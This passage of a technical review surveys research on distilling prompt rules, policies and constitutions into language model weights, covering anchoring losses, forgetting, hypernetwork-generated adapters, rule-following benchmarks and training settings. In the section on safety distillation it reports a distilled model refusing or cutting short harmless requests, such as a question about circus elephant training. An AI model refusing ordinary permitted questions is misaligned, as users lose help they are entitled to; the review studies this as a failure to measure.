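L = Σₜ KL(qₜ‖pₜ) + β Σₜ KL(qₜ‖q⁺ₜ)

The first term is the usual reverse KL between student and teacher. The second is a forward KL that makes the student's predictions with the rules more like its predictions without them. The gradient of this second term treats qₜ as a constant. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making the student's good answers without the rules more like its bad answers with them. The weight β was 0.5 in most experiments. Both terms use the same student-written answers, so the only extra computation is running the student on each answer once more with the rules in its prompt.

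A short proof shows that the average change in accuracy can't exceed √(KL/2), where KL is the sum of the second term's divergences over a whole answer. This limit is hard to use in practice because guaranteeing a change below 5 points would require a sum under 0.005 nats, even for an answer of several hundred tokens.

The measured results are more encouraging. Anchoring lowered the harm rate in 12 of the 14 configurations, by 7.2 points on average across all of them, and the share of questions that students got right both with and without the rules rose by 5.3 points. In the games, the anchored students scored as follows:

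| Game | Student size | Without lessons | With lessons | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 4 billion | 51.3 | 50.5 | 8.1 |
| Sokoban | 1.7 billion | 52.6 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| Frozen Lake | 4 billion | 69.5 | 65.4 | 19.7 |
| Frozen Lake | 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 70.1 | 13.3 |

The smaller student in Frozen Lake was the exception. Anchoring cut its win rate with the lessons from 86.5 to 70.1 percent and more than doubled its harm rate, although β was only 0.1. Without anchoring, this student played better with the lessons than its teacher did, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why. Anchoring pulled its play with the lessons towards its weaker play without them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a milder version of this problem on medical questions, losing 2.0 points with the prompt but gaining 3.6 without it. Before anchoring, it is therefore worth checking whether the rules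 still help the student. If they do, it may be better to leave them in the prompt or train for longer.

### Matching the teacher twice

A more obvious remedy is to train the student to match its teacher whether or not the student is shown the rules, by adding KL(q⁺ₜ‖pₜ) instead. If both matches were perfect, the student's two sets of predictions would be identical, but imperfect matches can leave them very different. The teacher described earlier opens its answers with "The" or "Since", each with probability 0.49. The student might almost always write "The" without the rules and "Since" with them. Each set of predictions would then have a reverse KL of only 0.58 from the teacher, but the KL between the two sets would be about 3.6.

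Wang and colleagues tried this loss on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With it, the student learned to answer without the prompt more slowly than with any other loss they tested. Its accuracy with the prompt fell to about 68 percent by step 20, then slowly recovered. That low was about 4 points below the 72.2 percent that Ye and colleagues had measured for this model and prompt before training.

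Different openings may not fully explain the result. Before training, a student with the prompt is identical to its teacher, so the added term starts at zero and should keep the student close to its original accuracy. The comparison is also based on only one model, one task and one run. Anchoring needed enough weight to prevent a similar fall. With β at 0.1, accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 70 percent at the same point in training.

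### Does on-policy training protect other abilities?

The substantial fall in safety accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw when they trained a Llama model on medical questions seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, whose student kept its medical accuracy after training on safety. However, the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Ye and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
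| Trained on | Safety | Medical questions |
| Tested on | Medical questions | Safety |
| Student | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
| Teacher | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
| Training steps | 50 | 100 |
| Learning rate | Chosen between 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Checkpoints in the main results | Best three | Last three |

The prompts alone do not explain the conflict, because Wang and colleagues took their Llama prompts directly from Ye and colleagues. The longer training and higher learning rate are more likely causes. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy on the training task could also hide forgetting if it favours earlier checkpoints.

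Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled larger models into smaller ones and separately varied the learning rate, the KL direction and whether the teacher or the student generated the answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Which model generated the answers mattered much less. These students were smaller and learned from specially trained teachers instead of prompts, so the rates may not carry over to distilled rules. But the results suggest that Ye and colleagues may have credited on-policy training with a benefit that came partly from a low learning rate.

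Other experiments suggest that training on student-written answers is not enough to prevent forgetting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model by on-policy self-distillation on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. Its mathematics score rose from 33 to 56 percent in the first stage. By the end, that score had fallen back to 34 percent, and its tool-use score had fallen from 49 percent before training to 10 percent. A reinforcement learning method that also trained on the model's own answers improved every category. In separate runs on a single subject, self-distillation most harmed tasks that partly resembled the training task. Medical and safety questions could resemble each other in this way, since both ask for a short answer between the same tags.

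Forgetting also depends on the teacher. *OPDArena* (2026) reports that students trained on their own answers generally forgot more with a teacher produced by supervised fine-tuning than with one produced by reinforcement learning. Self-distillation in which the teacher received extra information largely preserved other abilities. Training on the teacher's answers does not always cause much forgetting either. When Bhargava and colleagues tested their students on benchmarks they had not trained on, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent.

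Ye and colleagues' finding may well hold for their own model and settings, but a team that trains a different model for longer would have to retest its other abilities.

### When the rules have changed

A shop can avoid the harm from repeated rules by deleting them from the prompt, but revised rules are harder to keep out. If the seniors' discount falls from 15 to 10 percent, the quickest fix is to put the new rules in the prompt of the student that learned the old ones. Wang and colleagues do not test revised rules, but their results give reason for caution, because a student that does badly when shown the rules it learned may also do badly when shown a close variant.

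Anchoring could make this worse because it trains the student to answer as if the rules were not in its prompt. Since the revised text differs from the original by a single number, the student might learn to ignore both. It would then be less likely to repeat a discount by mistake, but also less likely to respond to a change in the discount.

The shop can test the student by putting the new rules in its prompt and asking for the price of the 60-dollar jacket. The correct answer is 54 dollars. An answer of 51 would mean that the student still applies the old discount from its weights, and 45.90 would mean that it applies both discounts. If the student fails, the shop could distil the new rules in another round of training, as Snell and colleagues did when they reassigned their task numbers. The new rules should come last, because Bhargava and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the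 order matters when two prompts contradict each other.

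## Rule sets and situations that were never distilled

A shop that changes one discount can retrain its assistant and check the new price. It has less control over situations that no rule mentions, and it may later want the same assistant to apply a library's fines or an airline's baggage fees. This raises three questions, each with its own evidence:

- Does a distilled principle affect situations that the training never covered?
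- Can a model absorb a new set of rules without a new training run?
- Does training on some sets of rules make a model better at following others in its prompt?

### A constitution and nonsense questions

Discount rules only concern prices, so broad principles are a better test of how widely behaviour learned from a distilled text generalises. In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), of the AI company Baseten, shortened and distilled Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave. The shortened text states its principles outright, whereas Anthropic's 2021 behaviour prompt mostly showed sample conversations. It puts safety first, then helpfulness, then honesty.

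The training questions were about violence and privacy and came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions about harmful subjects. The test questions came from BullshitBench, whose 100 questions make no real sense. One asks how to organise code review once programmers accept all of an AI tool's suggestions, given that they accept 64 percent now and the figure has been rising by 8 points a quarter. A good answer would point out that the trend need not continue to 100 percent. The researchers tested on 50 of these questions and rewrote the other 50 as sensible ones to detect a student that rejected everything.

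They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five ways, and no student ever saw the constitution:

| Method | Who wrote the answers | Training signal | Effect on nonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | Student | Teacher's score for each token | Clear improvement |
| Off-policy self-distillation | Teacher | Teacher's score for each token | No improvement |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | One score per answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No improvement |
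| Fine-tuning with self-criticism | Student, revising its own answers | Revised answers as hard labels | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning with outside criticism | Student, revising with Sonnet's feedback | Revised answers as hard labels | No improvement |

The on-policy student matched Gemini 3 Pro and came close to GPT-5.4, two leading models of the time. Four of the five students, including this one, stayed about equally helpful on the sensible questions and refused none of them.

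The score for each token was the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, which Shenfeld and colleagues use as a reward. Averaged over the student's own tokens, this reward is the negative reverse KL, so training has the same target as with full soft labels but a noisier signal. The off-policy student was trained with the same score on teacher-written tokens, so methods like SIEVE, which use soft labels, may not fail in the same way.

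The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and 50 questions. A rejection rate near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 7 points. Kirkby and O'Neill also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the student learned something like a principle. It may have become more sceptical in general. A different prompt might also have had the same effect, since Hao and colleagues improved a student's mathematics with a teacher that was told only to answer quickly. Distilling the same constitution without its passages on honesty would be a useful check.

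### Safer answers that explain less

An independent test had a worse outcome. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, gave a safety constitution to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can also read images. They trained the student on its own answers with reverse KL. A judge then compared its answers with the original model's, so a score of 50 means that the two were equally good. The last column is a separate safety test, called VLSBench, that did not contribute any training questions:

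| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | Safety on VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
| Constitution distillation | 64.5 | 25.0 | 99.5 |
| The same, with some forward KL | 50.8 | 45.9 | 68.5 |
| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 98.8 |

The plain version did generalise to new datasets. Besides VLSBench, it raised safety by 9 and 10 points on two tests of whether a request is dangerous in its particular situation. All of these tests concern safety, so this is a smaller change than going from questions about violence to nonsense questions.

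The distilled model's answers were shorter than the original model's, and judges usually preferred the originals. For example, when a user asked about training elephants for the circus, the original model described the usual methods and criticised them, while the distilled model first refused and then explained in general terms why the practice is cruel. However, on one of the situation tests, a separate measure of how effective the answers were rose from 85.6 to 90.4, so the distilled model had not become useless.

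Much of the problem came from the teacher, which wrote shorter and more cautious answers when the constitution was in its context. Reverse KL then made the student favour the most typical of these answers. Adding forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain restored most of the detail but removed nearly all the safety gain.

COPSD, Wen and colleagues' proposed remedy, fine-tunes the teacher with the constitution in its prompt before distillation. It trains the teacher on the original model's own answers to ordinary questions. For safety questions, it uses answers from stronger models, which the original model has rewritten in its own style and at its usual length. Part of the gain may come from those stronger models rather than from the constitution. But fine-tuning without the constitution or any distillation reached only 59.6 for safety and 56.5 for helpfulness.

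Training the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two reduced the student's safety score from 77.8 to 55.7. Leaving the model's own answers out of the teacher's training hardly affected safety but lowered the score on mathematics problems with images from 72.7 to 64.6.

Baseten's experiment could have missed this kind of damage because its 50 sensible questions were not about safety. A team that distils a constitution should also test the model on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and check whether the answers have become shorter.

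Narrow rules may also have to be applied in new situations. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) warns that students with about the same accuracy on questions like those they practised can differ when they have to apply a learned rule several times in a row. A shop might need this for a price that falls by the same percentage every week. Tests on single bills would not reveal the difference between students.

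### An adapter written in one pass

Ordinary distillation needs a new training run for every new text. *Doc-to-LoRA*, which researchers at Sakana AI published in February 2026, does most of the work in advance. It trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a text and writes a LoRA adapter for it:

1. The language model reads the new text once, and the hypernetwork receives the hidden states from each layer.
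2. For each layer, the hypernetwork condenses these states into eight vectors, however long the text is.
3. It turns each vector into one row of the adapter's matrix A and one column of B, which gives an adapter of rank 8.
4. The language model uses the adapter to answer questions without the text.

The hypernetwork learns to do this with the forward KL loss on teacher-written answers. If φ stands for its weights, θ for the language model's frozen weights and H_φ(c) for the adapter it writes for text c, the loss is:

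L(φ) = average of KL(P_θ(y | c, x) ‖ P_θ+H_φ(c)(y | x)), over texts c, questions x and answers y

Unlike ordinary off-policy distillation, this method also averages over texts, and it trains φ instead of fitting one adapter to one text. The researchers used about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages with ten generated questions each, and stored the teacher's 16 most probable tokens at each position. The language model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and the hypernetwork had 309 million.

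They compared the result with ordinary distillation on 100 questions about encyclopedia passages, from a dataset called SQuAD. The scores are relative to the same model with the passage in its prompt:

| Method | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 51% | 129 seconds |
| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 65% | 631 seconds |
| *Doc-to-LoRA* | 87% | 0.09 seconds |
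| Distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 9 seconds |

The researchers concede that ordinary distillation would probably overtake the hypernetwork if it had hundreds or thousands of questions per passage. SIEVE used thousands for the shop's rules. The hypernetwork was also less reliable on longer documents, reaching 86 percent of the in-context score on one collection but only about half on two others.

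None of these tests involved a set of rules. Nearly all asked for facts, including one that had the model recall a four-digit number hidden in a long text. The closest to rule-following is ROPES, where the model applies background knowledge from a passage to a new situation. On ROPES, *Doc-to-LoRA* reached 91 percent of the in-context score, and 92 percent when the researchers removed all question-answering datasets from the training data. This suggests that an adapter can hold general statements as well as facts, but a ROPES passage is much simpler than thirty discounts with conditions and exceptions.

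In another experiment, the adapter seems to have retained the topic of a question but lost the instruction that came with it. The researchers put the SQuAD passage in the prompt and the question in the adapter, along with an instruction to output nothing but the answer. The model's answers contained 59 percent of the correct wording, compared with 19 percent for a model without the passage, but only 4 percent of what it wrote belonged to the correct answer. An adapter that retained a shop's discount for senior citizens but lost the 50-dollar minimum would be of little use to the shop.

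Soft labels helped on this unusual test. Halfway through training, a hypernetwork trained on them recovered 39 percent of the correct wording, compared with 24 percent for one trained on hard labels.

The model retained its existing knowledge poorly. When the hypernetwork was given only the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the resulting adapter cut the model's score on SQuAD questions without their passages from 20 to 10 percent. Ordinary distillation of the same sentence did not lower the score. The hypernetwork's adapter probably lowered it because every training question was about the text in the adapter, so the hypernetwork learned to produce adapters suited only to such questions. The researchers suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data, which would serve the same purpose as the school exercises in the shop's training data.

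Later work has moved closer to rules. *vSFT* (2026) describes hypernetworks that generate adapters for code repositories and for the skills of AI agents, and itself uses one to absorb spoken-style feedback from a supervisor. *LatentSkill* (2026) also converts written skills into adapters. A skill contains instructions for carrying out a task, so it resembles a rule more than an encyclopedia passage does. Showing that a hypernetwork can transfer exact conditions would still require an experiment with the shop's thirty discounts or a similar list.

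### New rule systems in the prompt

A model that can follow any rules in its prompt has less need to absorb them into its weights. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to measure how well models use unfamiliar material in their prompts. One of its four categories tests how well models apply rule systems, using 566 tasks based on 140 texts. The texts average 12,200 tokens and cover game mechanics, mathematical systems, programming languages, laws and technical standards.

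Experts invented the material in CL-bench, altered existing material or chose obscure sources. A model without this material solved less than 1 percent of the tasks. This makes CL-bench a better test than the basketball problems, many of which a model could solve without seeing the rules.

An answer to a rule task counts only if it meets every requirement on a list of about 15. A model with a 90 percent chance of meeting each requirement independently would solve about 21 percent of the tasks. The best model in February 2026, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the rule tasks. Newer models have since replaced it, but the pattern of results is still informative. Every model solved more than 29 percent of the legal tasks, which mostly required finding and applying an explicit provision, while most solved fewer than 15 percent of the tasks on invented mathematics.

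The difficulty does not come from missing information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5 percent of the benchmark requirements it examined to something in the task or its text. It also reports that twelve existing methods did little better than giving the model the full text.

### Practice on many texts

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-CoT*, tried to improve the skill itself. They generated 705 texts with 4,179 questions, covering the same four categories as CL-bench but using none of its material. They then produced training answers as follows:

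1. A strong model reads a text and a question, picks out the relevant rules or facts, and reasons from them to an answer. It does not see the correct answer.
2. A second model checks the attempt against a list of requirements. If the attempt fails, the first model is told one requirement that it missed and tries again.
3. The software chooses the successful attempt that seems easiest for the student to learn from.
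4. The student trains on this attempt as a hard label, with the text still in its prompt.

The last step makes this different from context distillation. The student does not absorb any particular rules but practises using whatever rules it is given. The table shows the percentage of CL-bench's rule tasks that each student solved:

| Training | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
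| None | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Correct answers, without reasoning | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning from a teacher that saw the answer | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| *Context-CoT* | 12.7 | 6.2 |

The gains amount to about 19 and 21 tasks. For Qwen, Jin and colleagues tested statistical significance only for the gain over all four categories. Across these categories, the trained model solved 143 tasks that the original had failed, and failed 83 that the original had solved. If results changed as often on the rule tasks, the gain of 3.3 points would have a standard error of about 1.5. The gain is therefore probably real, but could be much smaller or larger.

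This is evidence of transfer to new rule sets, at least when the rules stay in the prompt, but it doesn't show that practising on rules caused the transfer, because the training also included facts, procedures and experimental data. Seeing many rule systems was not enough for the Qwen student, which gained nothing from training on correct answers alone. The quality of the reasoning mattered more. Removing the check against requirements lowered the Qwen student's score on rule tasks from 12.7 to 10.2. For Qwen, reasoning from a teacher that had seen the answer was no better than the original model's, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that correct formulas were a poor guide to other datasets.

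No published study seems to have tested the same idea with soft labels, by training a student on many rule sets and testing it on others. Such a study could give the teacher only the rules that apply to a question, as SIEVE does, and give the student the whole rulebook. *OPSDL* (2026) is fairly close, as it uses on-policy self-distillation over many long documents, with questions based on a short extract from each. But the documents are not rule sets, and its tests measure how well models handle long texts in general. It is therefore unknown whether soft labels can teach a model to follow rules in general.

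### When the new rules have a new form

Experiments with small networks suggest that training on many rules does not reliably prepare a network for new forms of rule. The networks were trained on thousands of invented rules and then had to work out a new one from examples. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reports that they handled new combinations of familiar parts as accurately as familiar combinations, but reached only 13 to 45 percent accuracy on forms of rule absent from training, such as a rule with three inputs instead of two.

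*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes a similar failure. The training rules all produced between two and eight words, and the networks could not learn a simple extension that went outside this range. When the researchers also removed rules that produced four words, the networks became unreliable at that length, even though training still included shorter and longer outputs.

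The results are a reason to test new forms of rule as well as new content, even though a language model has seen far more varied text than these networks and should generalise better. A student trained on percentage discounts with a minimum spend may handle a library's fines if they work the same way, but still make mistakes on an offer that makes every third item free.

### When learning one policy blocks another

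Training on a single rule set can make a model much worse at following others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow policies, which are documents that tell an AI agent how to serve customers, in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. Their generated policies define several tasks and the calculations each requires. In the hardest version, a calculation depends on conditions nested three deep.

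They replaced the policy in the prompt with an identifier, such as "#P12301". The training used hard labels in two stages. In the first, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model read paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and many simulated cases. In the second, it practised complete tasks with worked reasoning. The table gives scores in percent for the hardest version. The untrained model had the relevant policy in its prompt, except on IF-Eval, the general test of instruction-following:

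| Test | Untrained | After 1,000 practice tasks | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, given only its identifier | 53 | 16 | 47 |
| Learned policy, with changes listed in the prompt | 53 | 9 | 25 |
| New policy in the prompt | 53 | 7 | 5 |
| Questions about the learned policy | 76 | 59 | 13 |
| IF-Eval | 44 | 44 | 43 |

With enough training, the student did almost as well from the identifier as the untrained model did from the full text. But when its prompt contained a different policy, its success rate fell from 53 to 5 percent. Listing a few changes to the old policy in the prompt, as a shop might do to announce a new discount, worked better, but still less than half as well as before training.

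The IF-Eval score hardly changed despite the problem, so a stable score on a general instruction-following test is poor evidence that a student can still follow a new rulebook.

The student also became worse at answering questions about the policy as it got better at applying the policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the practice tasks taught it fixed solutions more than an understanding of the rules. A shop's assistant with this weakness might charge the right price but be unable to explain it to the customer.

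The size of the drop may be specific to this kind of training, which replaced every policy that the student practised with an identifier, so the student didn't need to keep reading policies in its prompt. Soft labels might do less damage, but Wang and colleagues found that restoring distilled prompts was harmful, which suggests that soft labels don't remove the problem. A natural remedy to try would be mixing in practice tasks with other policies in the prompt, as *Context-CoT* does with its texts.

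### Several rule sets in one model

Identifiers also let one model hold several policies. Liu and colleagues trained a single model on four policies with 3 to 12 tasks each. With 30,000 practice tasks, it scored 72 to 86 percent, and on every policy it did at least as well as a model trained on that policy alone. These policies had the simplest kind of conditions, so the result may not extend to policies with harder conditions.

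A model can also score highly when given the right identifier without using it, as Snell and colleagues' experiment with numbered tasks showed. Testing the model with wrong identifiers would show whether it uses them. In practice, another system also has to choose each customer's identifier.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) trained models to absorb a new passage from a single weight update. Their performance fell substantially when they had to retain several SQuAD passages at once.

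Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, keep the texts apart by distilling each into its own adapter. For each question, the system chooses one:

1. A search model compares the question with the original texts and picks the three or five closest.
2. The language model tries each of their adapters for a single token.
3. A small network picks the best adapter, using the search result, the model's hidden state and its uncertainty about the token.
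4. If the model is still very uncertain with that adapter, the system switches it off and the original model answers.

The measure of uncertainty is the first token's entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v). The table shows how well Qwen2.5 models answered questions about stories, measured by word overlap with the correct answers:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 13.1 | 15.0 |
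| One adapter, updated for each story in turn | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Separate adapters, chosen by the system from three | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Separate adapters, with the right one given | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| Three retrieved texts in the prompt | 21.1 | 47.4 |
| The right text in the prompt | 40.7 | 56.0 |

Repeatedly updating one adapter gave worse results than giving the model no story. Separate adapters avoided this, but for the larger model they did much worse than retrieving the text and putting it in the prompt. The adapters' main advantage is that answering takes less computation.

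Switching adapters off also protected other abilities. On commonsense questions, the smaller model scored 47.8 percent without adapters, 37.3 percent when the system always used one, and 45.6 percent with step 4.

Zheng and colleagues tested only stories and encyclopedia passages, and their last step could work less well on rules. Their answers were short, so the first token was a good indicator of whether the model knew the answer. A shop's assistant might open with "The total" and be sure of those words whether or not a discount applies. The search could also select the discount adapter for a school exercise about a 60-dollar coat, because the exercise resembles a shop question, and a student that has wrongly learned to answer 51 would show no uncertainty.

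Choosing one adapter is also not enough when a question needs two rule sets, such as the shop's discounts and the delivery company's charges. Adapters can be added together, as *Doc-to-LoRA* does for the parts of a long document. Stacking the matrices of two adapters gives the combined change B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but the rank grows with every text. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rank fixed by combining the hypernetwork's intermediate results before it generates the adapter, and reports that this works better than merging finished adapters.

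Neither method supplies rules about how the sets interact. As in simultaneous distillation, a teacher that reads each set separately cannot demonstrate them.

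## Training settings compared

A team distilling its own rules must choose about ten training settings, and the published values differ widely. Batches range from 4 to 128 answers, and runs from 50 to about 75,000 updates. Researchers have tested few of these values for distilling rules, and they use some mostly out of habit.

The table below compares five studies. Four of them distilled rules, system prompts or lessons. The fifth, *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, from Aalto University and the company System 2 AI, distilled facts from about 200 documents at a time. Its results may not carry over to rules, but it varied more settings than the others did. Its column describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the column for Asawa and colleagues describes the shop with 8,192 questions.

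| Setting | Asawa and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | Probably all | All | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 1,024 |
| Who writes the answers | Teacher | Student | Student | Student | Teacher |
| KL direction | Forward | Reverse | Reverse | Forward | Forward |
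| Tokens compared | Top 100 | Top 256 | Top 256, rescaled | All | All |
| Temperature in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers per batch | 64 | 128 | 64 or 128 | 8 | 4 |
| Updates | 256 | 50 | 90 or 100 | 400 | About 75,000 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 16,384, with the question | 512 to 16,384 | 512 to 16,384 | 8,192 | 512 |
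| Distinct questions | 8,192 | At most 6,400 | At most 12,800 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Answers read, with repeats | 16,384 | 6,400 | 6,400 to 12,800 | 3,200 | About 300,000 |

Wang and colleagues built on Ye and colleagues' code and trained all the weights, so Ye and colleagues probably did too.

### How much training a run contains

The shop data has 8,192 questions with one answer each, so two passes amount to 16,384 answers, or 256 updates of 64 answers each. Asawa and colleagues reach a batch of 64 by using eight chips that each process one answer at a time and adding up eight rounds of gradients before changing the weights.

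Ye and colleagues train for 50 updates of 128 new answers each, or 6,400 in total. The shop student is trained on about two and a half times as many answers, but half of them are repeats.

The runs also differ in how far they can move the weights. AdamW, the optimiser that Asawa and colleagues use, scales each gradient so that one update usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. The learning rate times the number of updates therefore roughly limits the total change to a weight. This limit is about 0.0026 for the shop student, 0.0005 for Wang and colleagues' longest runs and at most 0.00025 for Ye and colleagues', assuming a similar optimiser. A short run at a low learning rate may partly explain why Ye and colleagues saw so little forgetting.

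In the shop run, the learning rate warms up to its full value over the first 50 updates, a fifth of the run. With 4,096 questions, the run has only 128 updates, so the warm-up takes up 39 percent of it. If Asawa and colleagues kept the warm-up and the number of passes fixed, as their settings suggest, their students with more questions also trained for longer at the full rate. Some of the gain from extra questions could therefore come from extra training.

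One comparison avoids this problem because both students had the same number of updates. The student trained on 4,096 questions with one answer each scored almost four points higher than the student trained on 512 questions with eight answers each.

### Learning rate

The learning rate is probably the setting most likely to ruin a run, but none of the four studies of rules and prompts includes results for different rates. Ye and colleagues tried rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ but did not report how they compared. The best evidence comes from Piskorz and colleagues, who distilled larger models into smaller ones. A rate of 10⁻⁵ hardly affected unrelated abilities but 5 × 10⁻⁵ seriously damaged them, so the rates in the table are cautious by that standard.

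LoRA usually needs a higher rate. The adapter's matrix B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and the product BA grows slowly. Thinking Machines, a company whose Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models, distils mathematical reasoning into a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with these rates:

| Answers written by | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
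| Student | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

These rates are much higher than those in the first table. The student here is a base model that has not yet learned to answer questions, so training can damage fewer learned behaviours than it could in a finished assistant. The ratio between the columns is more useful to a shop than the rates themselves.

### All the weights or an adapter

Asawa and colleagues report that they tried LoRA and "saw worse performance", but they give no scores, rank or learning rate. If they kept the learning rate of 10⁻⁵, their adapter had 256 updates at a hundredth of the rate that Thinking Machines uses with teacher-written answers. Too little training may explain the worse performance.

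That explanation is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues trained adapters at half that rate for 400 updates and their student models improved a great deal. However, those students mainly had to tidy their notation, which may take a smaller change than memorising thirty discounts.

A small adapter could also lack capacity. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, accuracy rose with every increase in rank from 16 to 512. But at rank 128 the student answered 93.7 percent of questions about New York Times articles correctly, about the same as the 93.6 percent at rank 1,024 in the main experiment, which used smaller batches. An adapter of rank 1,024 is large. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it has half as many parameters as the matrix. The articles ran to 339,000 tokens, whereas the thirty discounts probably take fewer than a thousand, so a lack of capacity seems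 unlikely to have held back an adapter in the shop.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, directly compared training all of a model's weights with training an adapter, but they used tiny models and worked examples instead of rules. A student with 125 million parameters answered yes-or-no questions about texts from outside its training domain. It scored 60 to 63 percent when they trained all its weights and 58 to 64 percent with an adapter of rank 8. They report deviations of about 15 percent between evaluations, so there is no sign of a difference between the two methods. Training only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, left the student at about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

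Training with an adapter requires only one copy of the model in memory, because switching the adapter off turns the student back into the teacher. A shop that ends its discounts can delete the adapter to recover the original model.

### KL direction and temperature

Temperature affects training both in the loss and when a model writes answers. In the loss, a higher temperature flattens both models' distributions, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probability for the correct price of the jacket falls from 0.70 to 0.48, while its probability for the mistaken price of 45 rises from 0.06 to 0.14. The target stays the same, because a student that matches the full distribution at one temperature matches it at every other. When a model writes answers, a higher temperature makes them more varied.

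The researchers behind *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* varied both temperatures and the KL direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over their four collections of documents:

| Loss | Temperature in the loss | Answers written at 0.25 | Answers written at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 2 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Forward KL | 1 | not tested | 86.8 |
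| Reverse KL | 2 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Hard labels | none | 80.7 | 78.3 |

Forward KL did better than reverse KL throughout, and reverse KL at the normal temperature did little better than hard labels. All the students were trained on answers they had not written themselves, so this is evidence for using forward KL with stored answers, but it does not settle which is better for on-policy training.

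Training on more varied teacher answers helped with soft labels and hurt with hard labels. Suppose the teacher mistakenly writes 54 when its most probable token is 51. With hard labels, the student is trained to write 54. With soft labels, the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution at that position, which still favours 51, so the mistake only affects the text that follows.

A temperature of 2 in the loss would be risky with stored top-100 targets, because it increases the share held by the tokens outside the top 100. At that temperature, each token's weight is the square root of its probability. If 100,000 tokens outside the top 100 shared a probability of 0.001 equally, they would together hold about 85 percent of the flattened distribution in the jacket example. Real tails are less even, so the share would be smaller, but the top-100 list could still miss far more than it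 does at a temperature of 1. The researchers avoided this by comparing the full vocabulary.

### How many tokens to keep

None of the studies in the first table reports results for different values of k. Asawa and colleagues adopted k = 100 from Snell and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues give no reason for choosing 256. Wang and colleagues also keep 256 tokens and rescale the probabilities, which they say stops the student from exploiting low-probability tokens to lower its loss. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* keeps only 20 tokens in a recipe for learning to use software tools, with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a frozen teacher.

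Experiments on other tasks by Anshumann and colleagues and by Huang and Wei give some reason to avoid storing probabilities for very few tokens per position. Storing so few would also save little space, since even 256 tokens per position would take only about 6 gigabytes for the shop's 8,192 answers, if they average 500 tokens. A tail bucket for the probability of all other tokens needs no extra storage, since the software can calculate it from the stored probabilities.

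### Questions, passes and batch size

More distinct training questions usually help, but with diminishing returns. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, accuracy on the New York Times articles was 83.0 percent with 5 training questions for each test question, 95.5 percent with 50 and 96.8 percent with 200. A student trained on hard labels reached 93.3 percent with 200 questions, and the soft-label student nearly matched that with 20.

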